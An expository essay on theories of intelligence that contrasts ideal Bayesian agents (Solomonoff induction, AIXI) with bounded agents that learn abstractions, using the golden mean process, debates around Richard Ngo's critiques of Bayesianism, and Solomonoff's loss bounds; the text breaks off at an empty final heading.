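# Learning Useful Imperfect Models: Abstraction and the Ideal Bayesian Agent as Rival Foundations for a Theory of Intelligence

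## Ideal Bayesian agents, bounded agents and abstractions

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a person. A theory of intelligence should explain how an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings learns to predict them and act well in them. One family of theories begins with an ideal reasoner that has unlimited computation and weighs every possible exact description of the world against the evidence. Ray Solomonoff developed the theory of how such a reasoner predicts from the 1960s on, and Marcus Hutter extended it to choosing actions in 2000.

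A second family of theories starts from the fact that real agents have limited computation, memory and data. Such a bounded agent needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict its observations or the effects of its actions, and that model has to leave out most of the world. On this view, learning what to leave out is the core of intelligence.

### Bayesian updating on a small example

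The "golden mean process" generates an endless string of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0. After a 0, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the string never contains two 1s in a row. *The Elusive Present* (2015), a paper on hidden structure in such strings, uses this process as its first test case. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* explains that the name comes from the growth in the number of permitted strings. There are 89 of length nine and 17,711 of length twenty, and each extra symbol multiplies the count by roughly 1.618, the golden mean.

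Let *p* be the long-run frequency of 1s. A 1 can only come after a 0, and it follows half of the 0s, so *p* = (1 − *p*)/2, which gives *p* = 1/3.

Now show the string to an observer who does not know the rule. A Bayesian observer needs two things before the first symbol arrives. The hypothesis class is the set of possible descriptions among which the observer will choose. The prior gives each of them a probability in advance of any data. For this purpose, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain, a complete hypothesis is simply a probability for every possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. Suppose the class has three members, each with prior 1/3:

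- a fair coin, which prints a 1 with probability 1/2 every time;
- a biased coin, which prints a 1 with probability 1/3 every time;
- the true rule.

Each new symbol turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis in the light of the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior *w*(ν) of a hypothesis ν by the probability ν(*x*) that it gave to the observed string *x*, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

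$$w(\nu \mid x)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(x)}$$

Suppose the machine has just printed a 0, and the next nine symbols are 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. The fair coin gives this string probability (1/2)⁹, or 1/512. The biased coin gives it (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁶, about 1/308. The true rule gives it 1/64, because three of the nine symbols follow a 1 and are therefore certain, while the other six each have probability 1/2. The last row of the table assumes that the same nine symbols then appear a second time.

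| Symbols seen | Fair coin | Biased coin | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 28.3% | 47.8% |
| 6 | 15.6% | 21.9% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 75.0% |
| 18 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 94.4% |

The observer predicts by averaging the predictions of all three hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors, so it never has to choose one hypothesis. This average is called the Bayes mixture. After eight symbols, the last of them a 1, the mixture still gives probability 14.7% to a second 1, which cannot happen. At the same point nine symbols later, that probability has fallen to 3.4%.

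Log loss measures such mistakes in bits of surprise. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so an even bet scores 1 bit and a certainty that comes true scores 0. Over the nine symbols, the total loss is 9 bits for the fair coin, 8.26 for the biased coin and 6 for the true rule. Per symbol that is 1, 0.918 and 0.667, and since exactly one third of the string's symbols are 1s, these are also the long-run averages. (The middle figure is the uncertainty of a two-to-one split, which *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) gives as 0.9183 bits for this same process.) No predictor can average less than two thirds of a bit per symbol in the long run, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real randomness in the machine.

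Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler ran a larger version of the exercise in *Inferring Markov Chains*, with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped. Their hypotheses were Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from the last few. With chains of memory one, the posterior converged on the correct probabilities as data accumulated. When they compared chains with memories of one to four symbols, memory one was the most probable given any reasonable amount of data, although with 100 symbols or fewer there was some chance of a longer chain fitting noise.

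### A grain of truth

If the true rule is removed from the class of three, only the two coins remain. The biased coin predicts better than the fair one by about 0.08 bits per symbol, so its posterior probability approaches 1 and the observer becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis. However much data it sees, the observer keeps giving probability 1/3 to a second 1, and its predictions remain a quarter of a bit per symbol worse than the true rule's.

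The missing condition is called a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines a prior as containing a grain of truth if it assigns positive probability to the truth, and applies this to the behaviour of other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer and uses it for the whole environment. Statisticians call the same condition realizability, and its failure misspecification. Given any positive prior probability on the truth, theorems guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities, and a tiny prior only makes this slower.

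The condition is easy to break when the world contains other reasoners. Leike and colleagues give the example of two players who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider "Tit for Tat" possible (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), the best reply falls outside the set of strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment".

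### Solomonoff induction: every program as a hypothesis

One way to guard against leaving out the truth is to leave out nothing that a computer could produce. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction over all computer programs, with shorter programs given more prior weight. Fix a universal machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The probability of seeing a string that begins with *x* is then

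$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over every minimal program *p* whose output starts with *x*. A program is minimal if it would no longer print *x* with bits cut off the end, and this restriction avoids counting padded copies. If someone chooses each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, which is its weight in the sum. So *M*(*x*) is the probability that a computer fed random bits prints output starting with *x*.

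Short programs dominate, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast a string of one thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which a program can usually print only by containing it.

Programs can also describe random processes. For the golden mean string, a program can consist of the rule followed by one extra bit for each free choice after a 0. The nine symbols above then take the length of the rule plus six bits. A program that copies its input to its output, the counterpart of the fair coin, takes its own length plus nine bits. Log loss and program length are both measured in bits here, so they can be compared directly. The rule saves a third of a bit per symbol on average, and if it takes 30 bits more to write down than the copying program, it gives a shorter total description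 after about 90 symbols.

The choice of *U* is somewhat arbitrary. Any string, however complicated, would count as simple on a machine built with that string wired in. To avoid this, Rathmanner and Hutter assume a "natural" machine without such biases, but they concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff induction only predicts. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also acts. It lives through cycles numbered 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action in one line:

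$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the environment, ℓ(*q*) is its length, and *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is what the machine prints when it runs *q* on a lifetime of actions. The last sum adds the Solomonoff weights of all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and would then produce one particular future. The bracket in front of it is the total reward in that future.

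To the left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for the next cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then. The outermost "arg max" returns the action to take now. The agent learns only by dropping programs that contradict the history from the last sum.

### What is perfect about a perfect-model agent

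AIXI is the standard example of a perfect-model theory. "Perfect" here means that the exact truth about the environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that computation is unlimited. AIXI still starts without knowing which program generates its environment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares it to an ideal scientist who narrows down the possibilities as data come in. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that other agents can earn more reward in particular environments, although none does better on the weighted average over all of them.

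The first assumption rests on the idea that a computer could simulate any physical process, which Genewein and colleagues describe as widely accepted, if not undisputed. The second is far from true for any physical agent. With just two actions and two possible responses per cycle, a plan for twenty cycles has 4²⁰ branches, about a trillion, and each needs a sum over infinitely many programs. Some of those programs keep running without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "only limit-computable", meaning that a procedure exists whose successive answers approach the right one, but it gives no sign of when they have reached it.

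### Abstraction

A bounded agent does something that has no place in the AIXI formula. It throws information away on purpose.

A metro map is an everyday example of an abstraction, a summary that keeps some distinctions in the world and discards the rest. It keeps the order of the stations and the places where lines meet, and drops distances, bends and streets. In a network of 200 stations, 8 bits are enough to name any station, while a position to the nearest metre in a city 30 kilometres square takes about 30 bits. Searching for a route over 200 stations also takes far less computation than searching over 900 million square metres. Passengers can still use the map to board the right train, but it is a poor guide for deciding whether to walk, because two stations far apart on the map may be five minutes apart on foot.

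Abel (2022), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents that learn from reward, gives the example of a hiker returning to a tent. The hiker could describe the forest in endless detail, down to whether the bridge is four paces away or five, but six states are enough for getting home, including the bridge, the camp and three regions of woodland west of the river. The smaller model lets the hiker predict further ahead and leaves less to explore, though Abel adds that six states would be far too few for some problems. He argues that a good abstraction should be easy to discover, speed up learning and lead to behaviour that earns high reward. Ease of discovery matters because an abstraction doesn't help a bounded agent if finding it takes more time than it saves.

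In the golden mean process, one abstraction keeps all the predictive accuracy and another loses some. The 17,711 possible histories of twenty symbols fall into two cases, those ending in 0 and those ending in 1, and an agent that remembers only this one bit predicts as well as any agent can. An agent that remembers nothing and always gives a 1 probability 1/3 does worse by a quarter of a bit per symbol. That loss matters to someone betting on the next symbol, but someone estimating how many 1s the machine will print in a year can forget the last symbol and lose almost nothing.

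### Shortcut or subject

The debate is about where an explanation of intelligence should start. Nobody in it claims that real agents have perfect models. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves grant that scientific models may never be completely correct, and that such models succeed when their predictions are accurate enough for current purposes.

If abstraction is a practical shortcut, a theory of intelligence starts with the ideal agent and treats real agents as approximations to it. They are intelligent to the extent that they come close to the ideal, and every distinction they discard is a loss that more resources would let them recover. A theory that takes abstraction as its proper subject starts with a limited agent that has a purpose, and its main task is to explain which distinctions that agent keeps. The ideal agent is little help with this task because it doesn't need to choose what to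 keep. AIXI, as Hutter describes it, stores its entire history and has perfect memory.

An ideal Bayesian agent can also arrive at an abstraction when the abstraction loses no information useful for prediction. For example, the program that Solomonoff induction favors on the golden mean string uses only the last symbol. But an ideal agent has no reason to give up a distinction that still carries information about its future rewards, while bounded agents routinely give up such distinctions.

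The two views also lead to different expectations. On the shortcut view, guarantees proved for the ideal agent should hold in weaker form when computation is scarce, and an agent's model should move towards the exact truth as its computational budget grows. On the other view, the best model for a small budget need not be an approximation of the truth, and a change of purpose should change what the agent represents even when the world stays the same. For example, the two people watching the machine represent it differently because one is betting on the next symbol and the other is counting 1s over a year.

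## Arguments over whether the ideal Bayesian agent explains thinking

Doubts about the ideal Bayesian agent go back to the book that gave it its modern form, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. But he applied the theory only to what he called "small worlds", descriptions of a situation that leave nearly everything out.

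His best-known example is an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose each egg in the finished omelette is worth 1 point, a ruined omelette is worth nothing, and washing the saucer subtracts 0.2. If the chance of a rotten egg is *r*, the bowl is worth 6(1 − *r*) on average, the saucer 5.8 − *r*, and throwing the egg away 5. The saucer is therefore best when *r* is between 4% and 80%.

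The calculation is easy because someone has already decided to consider one egg's freshness and ignore next week's breakfasts. Savage had no general rule for deciding this, and thought it might come down to judgment and experience. He also thought it absurd to ask people to plan their whole lives in one choice, which is roughly how AIXI plans.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, changed the method of choosing as well as the size of the problem. His article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a chooser with limited information and limited ability to calculate, who searches until an option is good enough. A house seller using this method sets a price and accepts the first offer above it. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the seller's price is 80, the sale takes five offers on average and brings in about 90. The seller doesn't have to list the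 possible futures. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, connects Simon's article with the idea that people succeed because their methods suit the environments they tend to meet.

### Momentum, fitness and a giant lookup table

A theory of intelligence might turn out to be like the theory of momentum in physics or the theory of fitness in biology. Momentum has an exact equation, which physicists can use to prove things about any moving object. Fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can write down a simple formula that takes an organism's basic traits and gives the number of descendants it will leave, because that number depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Sceptics of the ideal agent expect intelligence to be like fitness, because brains and artificial neural networks are both messy.

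The comparison with fitness is less damaging than it looks, because a concept can be hard to compute in any real case and still support a precise theory. Biologists have exact equations that take fitness as an input. The Price equation, for instance, calculates the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next from how the trait varies with number of offspring and how faithfully parents pass it on.

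In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo more directly attacks the philosophical claim that the ideal Bayesian reasoner explains what is good and bad about all other reasoning. He does not object to Bayesian statistics. He quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that whatever approximation people use, its "failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory".

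Ngo's main argument borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block about a machine called Blockhead, which consists only of a lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive within a million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligent agent for that long. With one bit of input per second, a table covering just five minutes would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ngo thinks it would clearly be a mistake to study Blockhead in order to understand advanced AI, because it could never exist and, more importantly, it does nothing that resembles reasoning.

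Ngo concludes that an idealised version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process itself. An ideal Bayesian has to list every possible program and run each one up to the present moment. Ngo sees this as simulating every possible universe, which merely happens to give the same answers as thinking when resources are infinite.

The analogy between Solomonoff induction and Blockhead is only partly fair. Somebody has to fill in Blockhead's table in advance, so the table doesn't explain how an ignorant agent learns anything. An agent using Solomonoff induction does start out ignorant, and the formula explains why simple regularities take less data to learn than complicated ones. But like Blockhead, Solomonoff induction leaves out the procedure. Its formula doesn't indicate which hypotheses a reasoner should consider when there is time for only a few.

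Ngo also asks what it would mean for a person to become more like an ideal Bayesian. The ideal agent never returns to old evidence, because it has already drawn every possible conclusion from that evidence. It considers every far-fetched hypothesis, describes the entire universe in each one and calculates probabilities to unlimited precision. It gains nothing from making predictions in advance. People who copied any of this would reason worse. Useful advice, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, doesn't depend on any proof about ideal agents. Ngo would still represent beliefs as numbers and judge them with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as log loss.

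A commenter on the essay answers that the ideal is useful even where people shouldn't imitate it, because it leads them to ask why they should differ from it. For example, people benefit from predicting in advance because they tend to invent explanations after the fact. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal as a teaching aid, but the explanation for the difference comes from psychology.

### Probabilities for hypotheses that are all false

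Bayesian philosophers usually attach probabilities to propositions, which are either true or false. Ngo (2024), in *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, argues that most knowledge consists of models, which are almost never exactly true. For example, every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre, so if the Earth were exactly a sphere, it would have no mountains. Taken strictly, "the Earth is a sphere" is therefore as false as "the Earth is flat", and both deserve probability zero.

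Ngo therefore wants degrees of truth for whole models. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be entirely right, but it is closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics, which is closer than Aristotle's. He admits that he cannot define these degrees, and notes that the philosopher Karl Popper tried and failed. In his view, Bayesian reasoning remains valid in the special case where someone has already written down all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. This requirement is close to the grain of truth condition.

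John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, agrees that the problems are real but rejects the remedy. If someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the error is measured in metres, and calling the statement 0.9 true hides the size of that error. He argues that vague words have several meanings and that listeners use context to pick one. In one of Ngo's examples, someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and learns that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. A truth value of 0.4 would not show which kind of water the question was about.

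Wentworth thinks Bayesian models can handle vagueness with latent variables, which are quantities that a model includes but nobody observes directly. His example is the temperature of an ideal gas, a simplified gas whose particle velocities follow a bell curve that widens as the temperature rises. Someone who knew every velocity would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature, because nearby temperatures could have produced the same velocities. With *N* particles moving in three dimensions, the remaining uncertainty is about √(2/(3*N*)) times the temperature, which is 8% for a hundred particles and negligible for a roomful of air. The meaning of a word could be uncertain in the same way, even to someone who knew all the physical facts.

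Ngo replies with the example of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. He asks whether "humanity" includes people who have genetically engineered themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. If the friend never considered these cases, Ngo thinks there is no fact about what the prediction meant. Wentworth would describe the same situation as a latent variable whose value nothing can determine. Both descriptions seem to allow the same guesses about what the friend would say next, so the dispute is largely about how to describe the situation.

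Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggests a more precise way to define degrees of truth, which is to treat each model as a prediction with noise added and measure its truth by how little noise is required for it to fit. "500 metres away" then becomes a bell curve centred on 500 metres. A model that requires a curve ten times as wide loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on each measurement. But the score depends on which measurements someone takes. Ngo remarks that the spherical Earth is useful for astronomy and terrible for deciding where to ski. If all the models are false, ranking them requires a purpose or at least a choice of data, and on this point the argument favours those who start from bounded agents.

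Jesse Clifton asks what a Bayesian probability means when all the hypotheses considered are false. It could be the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth among them, or its probability on the false supposition that one of them is true. Ngo objects that on either reading the second-best hypothesis might receive an arbitrarily low probability. In the golden mean example, the probability of the fair coin hypothesis falls towards zero even though its rival is equally false and predicts only slightly better.

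Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, agrees with Ngo about vagueness but disagrees with him about models. He argues that people think in vague concepts such as baldness, so vagueness affects thought as well as conversation. But he also argues that a model can be written as a program, which is a string of bits, and that each bit is a small proposition. He doubts that anyone could do mathematics without propositions. Ngo replies that propositions are fine for describing the inside of a model, and that the difficulty is in saying how well the whole model fits the world.

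### Limits as the source of intelligence

Some critics of the ideal go further and argue that intelligence consists of finding and exploiting abstractions, which agents do only because their resources are limited. On this view, an agent with unlimited resources would lack what a theory of intelligence has to explain.

The invention of new hypotheses is a good example. Aronowitz describes the psychologist Dedre Gentner's account, in which Johannes Kepler compared the force that moves the planets with light, carried over the structure of what he knew about light, and then adjusted his understanding of both. Aronowitz notes that an agent with an unlimited ability to construct hypotheses never needs to do this. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* makes the same point with curve fitting, saying that someone who only fits straight lines to data will never be led to a parabola, however carefully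 they update.

Some people who once found the bolder claim convincing no longer do. Search used to seem the great gap in the ideal. Real learners can't try all programs, and a search that favours simple hypotheses seemed to need some special, unknown method that would contain all the interesting structure of intelligence. That preference now seems easy to get, almost by accident, because many ordinary training methods already have it. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* argues, by its own account "with a lot of hand waving", that fitting a large neural network to data amounts to a crude version of Solomonoff induction. If so, the ideal explains far more about real learning than it once appeared to.

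One difficulty with this reply is that training a network might resemble Solomonoff induction while the trained network does something quite different when it is given a new problem. People who accept the analogy for training disagree about whether it also applies to how the trained network works.

Another difficulty is that a preference for simplicity produces abstraction only when data are scarce. On the golden mean string, a Solomonoff learner favours a cruder description until it has seen enough symbols to justify the extra length of the true rule. A person with a poor memory, or two seconds to decide, has to simplify however much data there is, and a preference for short programs doesn't explain which details that person should drop.

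### The defence of a simple general theory

Defenders of the ideal use Occam's razor to argue that a simple theory of intelligence should exist. A theory of which coastlines are possible can be much simpler than an equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. Similarly, human intelligence is full of accidents of evolution and of the brain's hardware, but a theory of all possible minds needn't describe them. Such a theory might even be more basic than physics, since it covers how anyone should look for the laws of physics.

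On this view, the foundation includes Solomonoff induction, AIXI and some limits on computation. Theorists can study what an agent could do in a reasonable number of steps without specifying its computer. The theory becomes messier as it accounts for a particular machine, environment and set of goals. It would be useful in the same way as complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for any computer. Engineers can't get the best program for a task from complexity theory, but they can learn from it that no fast general method exists.

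The argument is weakest where it moves from "basic" to "simple". People use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, but mathematics is more complicated than the game. Better methods can also be more complicated. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying large matrices needs fewer steps than the schoolbook method but is harder to describe. The razor gives some reason to look for a simple theory of all minds, but it can't guarantee that the theory would explain much about existing minds.

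Another defence is that other sciences learn a great deal from limits that no real system can reach. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* sarcastically suggests that, by Ngo's reasoning, scientists should also give up linear approximations and thermodynamics, which treats finite systems as if they had infinitely many particles. The reply in the same discussion is that scientists accept each of these limits because it has worked in practice. Ngo adds that where no model has yet been shown to work, people can easily overrate the available mathematics, because only proofs look like progress.

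The defenders' best comparison is with the Carnot engine, an abstract heat engine of the greatest possible efficiency. Between a hot source at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and a cold one at *T*꜀, it turns a fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the heat into work, so no engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can be more than 50% efficient. A commenter on Ngo's essay observes that nobody improves a car by writing thermodynamic equations on the engine casing, but a good engine designer knows about the Carnot engine. The commenter thinks a good designer of AI should know about Solomonoff induction for the same reason.

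The comparison also supports the other side. An engine that reaches the Carnot limit runs infinitely slowly and delivers no power. In 1975 the physicists Curzon and Ahlborn calculated the efficiency at which a simple model engine delivers the most power. It is 1 − √(*T*꜀/*T*ₕ), or 29% for the same temperatures. They had to add an assumption about how fast heat flows, but they kept the concepts of the older theory. A theory of bounded agents might likewise borrow the concepts of the ideal theory but have its own optimum. The two ideals also differ in practice, because an engineer can measure both temperatures with a thermometer, whereas no general procedure can find the shortest program that describes an environment.

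One proposal from the defenders is to judge any theory of intelligence by three properties that would make it useful:

- **Robust definitions.** Arbitrary choices in the mathematics should make little difference. Solomonoff induction does fairly well here, because a change of universal machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. AIXI does worse, since a bad enough choice of machine can affect its behaviour for good.
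- **Self-optimisation.** An agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves open. Bayesians with different priors, for example, usually come to agree as they see the same data.
- **Continuous relaxation.** The theory should have a smooth version that a computer can improve in small steps, since nearly all successful machine learning works this way. Training a language model to predict the next word may be such a version of Solomonoff induction.

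Theories that treat the agent as a program inside one particular physical machine do poorly by these standards, because the best program for one computer may not even run on another. That result is partly built into the tests, since any test that rewards independence from hardware will favour an agent that has no hardware. The tests are still fair for a theory of abstraction, because few people would find the theory useful if its definition of a good summary changed with the units of measurement.

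Cole Wyeth, one of the defenders, has since moved some way towards the critics. In an early comment on Ngo's 2024 essay, he was not convinced that fuzzier truth values were needed, since observations are fairly definite and models have to be tested against them. By about mid-2025 he was "increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence". He had come to doubt that an agent inside the universe ever has the truth among its hypotheses. (An exact description of the universe would have to include the agent itself.) He credited Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, with arguing this well. He also thought that a limit on running time probably rules out a mixture over everything computable. He still endorses Bayesian methods when someone can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth, which is nearly the special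 case that Ngo allows.

### What an ideal model leaves open about inner workings

Aronowitz argues that a scientist who accepts the ideal as a standard still can't use it to settle what is going on inside the real people who approximate it. Her example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then learns that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which they like less than the Xi'an noodles, and now the Xi'an noodles seem the best choice. Experiments have found many such reversals. They look irrational because an option nobody will choose shouldn't change the ranking of the other two.

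Howes and colleagues explained such reversals in 2016 with an agent that has stable preferences but knows them only imprecisely. A comparison with a third dish then gives the agent information about its own tastes. Suppose dishes are worth anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A dish the agent knows nothing about is worth 0.5 on average, but one that beats another random dish is worth 2/3 on average. If the eggplant is worth 0.6, the agent sensibly chooses it before the comparison and the other dish afterward, given what it knows about its tastes each time.

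Thomas Icard's account, also from 2016, treats degrees of belief as dispositions to produce samples, and Aronowitz extends it to preferences. The sampling is like a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from the curve, though the box contains only pegs and no representation of the curve. On this reading, the diner's preferences are whatever the sampling tends to produce, with no hidden preferences behind them, and they really do depend on the menu.

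Aronowitz adjusts the two accounts until their mathematics is identical. They then predict the same choices but differ on which part of the agent holds its preferences, and so on the sense in which it is rational. She argues that nearly every theory of approximate rationality has a rival of this kind, and that picking whichever is closer to the ideal doesn't resolve the matter. Which one is closer can be unclear until someone specifies the environments in which success counts.

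Aronowitz's example is a problem for the view of abstraction as a shortcut. If real agents approximate the ideal, we should be able to say what in them corresponds to its prior, hypotheses and utilities, but in the example two incompatible answers fit equally well. A similar question arises for theories of abstraction when some part of a brain or a network is called a "model".

### Disagreements that evidence could decide

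No experiment will show whether "intelligence" should refer to the ideal or to what limited agents do. Bayesian reasoning as an ideal is also hard to refute, as Ngo complains in the discussion of *Against strong bayesianism*. A commenter there replies that the ideal would fail if something outperformed the ideal Bayesian agent in a case where that agent's behaviour can be calculated. But the agent is by definition the best possible on average over its own prior, so a defender could always blame a defeat in one environment on the prior.

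Narrower claims are easier to test. Mathematicians can work out which guarantees still hold when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, or when the agent has a fixed amount of time. Experiments can test whether a trained network approximates the ideal on new problems, because the ideal answer is known exactly for small problems. For instance, researchers could train a network on many strings that all begin with a 0, with the rest of each string generated by the fair coin, the biased coin or the golden mean process, chosen with equal probability. If the network predicts as the Bayes mixture does, then after the string 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 it should assign a probability of 14.7% to the next symbol being 1.

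The commenter also claims that Bayesian methods are indispensable when data are scarce, and that neural networks fail on problems with only a few thousand data points. Networks first trained on large amounts of other data now often work with only a handful of examples. This counts against the claim about networks, but they may still be relying on Bayesian reasoning, since the earlier training could have given them something like a good prior.

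Experiments can also test the disagreement over purpose. Researchers can give people or networks the same environment with different goals, or the same goal with more time to think, and measure which distinctions they keep. If extra time mainly brings back details that the task doesn't need, the shortcut view gains support. If the details people keep still depend on the goal when they have time to spare, a theory of intelligence has to explain that choice of details, which the ideal agent never makes.

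## What is proved about perfect-model agents, and where the proofs stop

The main guarantee for an ideal Bayesian reasoner concerns prediction, and its proof takes a few lines. A Bayes mixture ξ gives a string *x* the sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it, each multiplied by its prior weight *w*. No term in that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true environment μ alone:

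$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(x)\;\ge\;w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into log losses and reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

An observer who predicts with the mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/*w*(μ)) bits more in total than one who knew the true distribution μ from the start, however long the string gets.

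The observer who considered two coins and the true rule of the golden mean process gave the rule a prior weight of 1/3. Not knowing the rule can add at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, to that observer's total log loss. By Bayes' rule, the exact amount added at any point is the base-2 logarithm of the rule's posterior divided by its prior. After nine symbols the posterior was 75%, so the added loss was log₂(0.75 × 3), or 1.17 bits. After eighteen symbols it was 1.50 bits, so the rest of the infinite string can add less than a tenth of a bit.

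### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff induction gives an environment μ whose shortest program is *K*(μ) bits long a weight of about 2^(−*K*(μ)). Substituting this weight into the inequality shows that the total extra loss is at most *K*(μ) bits, plus a constant that depends on the choice of prior.

In a deterministic environment, someone who knows the rule has zero loss, so the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most *K*(μ) bits. A wrong guess means that the predictor gave the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to its loss, so it makes at most *K*(μ) wrong guesses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the same bound for this case. In a random environment, each symbol on which the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 adds, on average, at least 0.029 bits to the predictor's loss beyond that of someone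 who knows the true probabilities. For an environment with a 100-bit program, the expected number of such symbols is therefore below 3,500, out of infinitely many.

This result assumes less than most results about learning. The symbols may depend on the entire past, and the environment's behavior may change, provided a program can describe the changes. The derivation doesn't even need μ to be true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts, which the mixture weights in proportion to their records. The mixture never falls more than log₂(1/*w*) bits behind an expert with prior weight *w*. For a Solomonoff predictor, this bound applies to every computable predictor, even in a world that no program describes.

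The bound is weak when *K*(μ) is large. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for the environment is longer than *m* bits, the predictor could get all of its first *m* guesses wrong. If an exact description of the environment takes a billion bits, the bound is useless for the first billion guesses. But the inequality also covers short programs that are only roughly right, and the guarantee for early guesses comes from comparing the predictor with those, so even the ideal predictor relies on approximate models for its early success in a complicated world.

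### What AIXI maximises

For agents that act, the usual yardstick is the Legg–Hutter score, named after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It averages an agent's expected reward *V* over all computable environments, using the same weights that favour short programs:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action after each possible history. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and later ones count for less. No policy scores higher than AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial, because it is essentially AIXI's definition. A more informative theorem shows that, as AIXI learns, its estimate of the reward its own behaviour will bring converges on the true value. The theorem doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes.

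Researchers still use AIXI as the upper end of the scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence below it on a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores. They argue that AIXI should be compared with a whole training procedure rather than a finished network, because AIXI starts learning from nothing. As a set of tests broadens towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually beat any specialised system that has the same data. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adopts the same upper bound, but adds that every real agent trains on some restricted family of environments. Choosing that family is therefore a design decision, and a high average score over all computable worlds does little to guide it.

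### No computer can match the ideal

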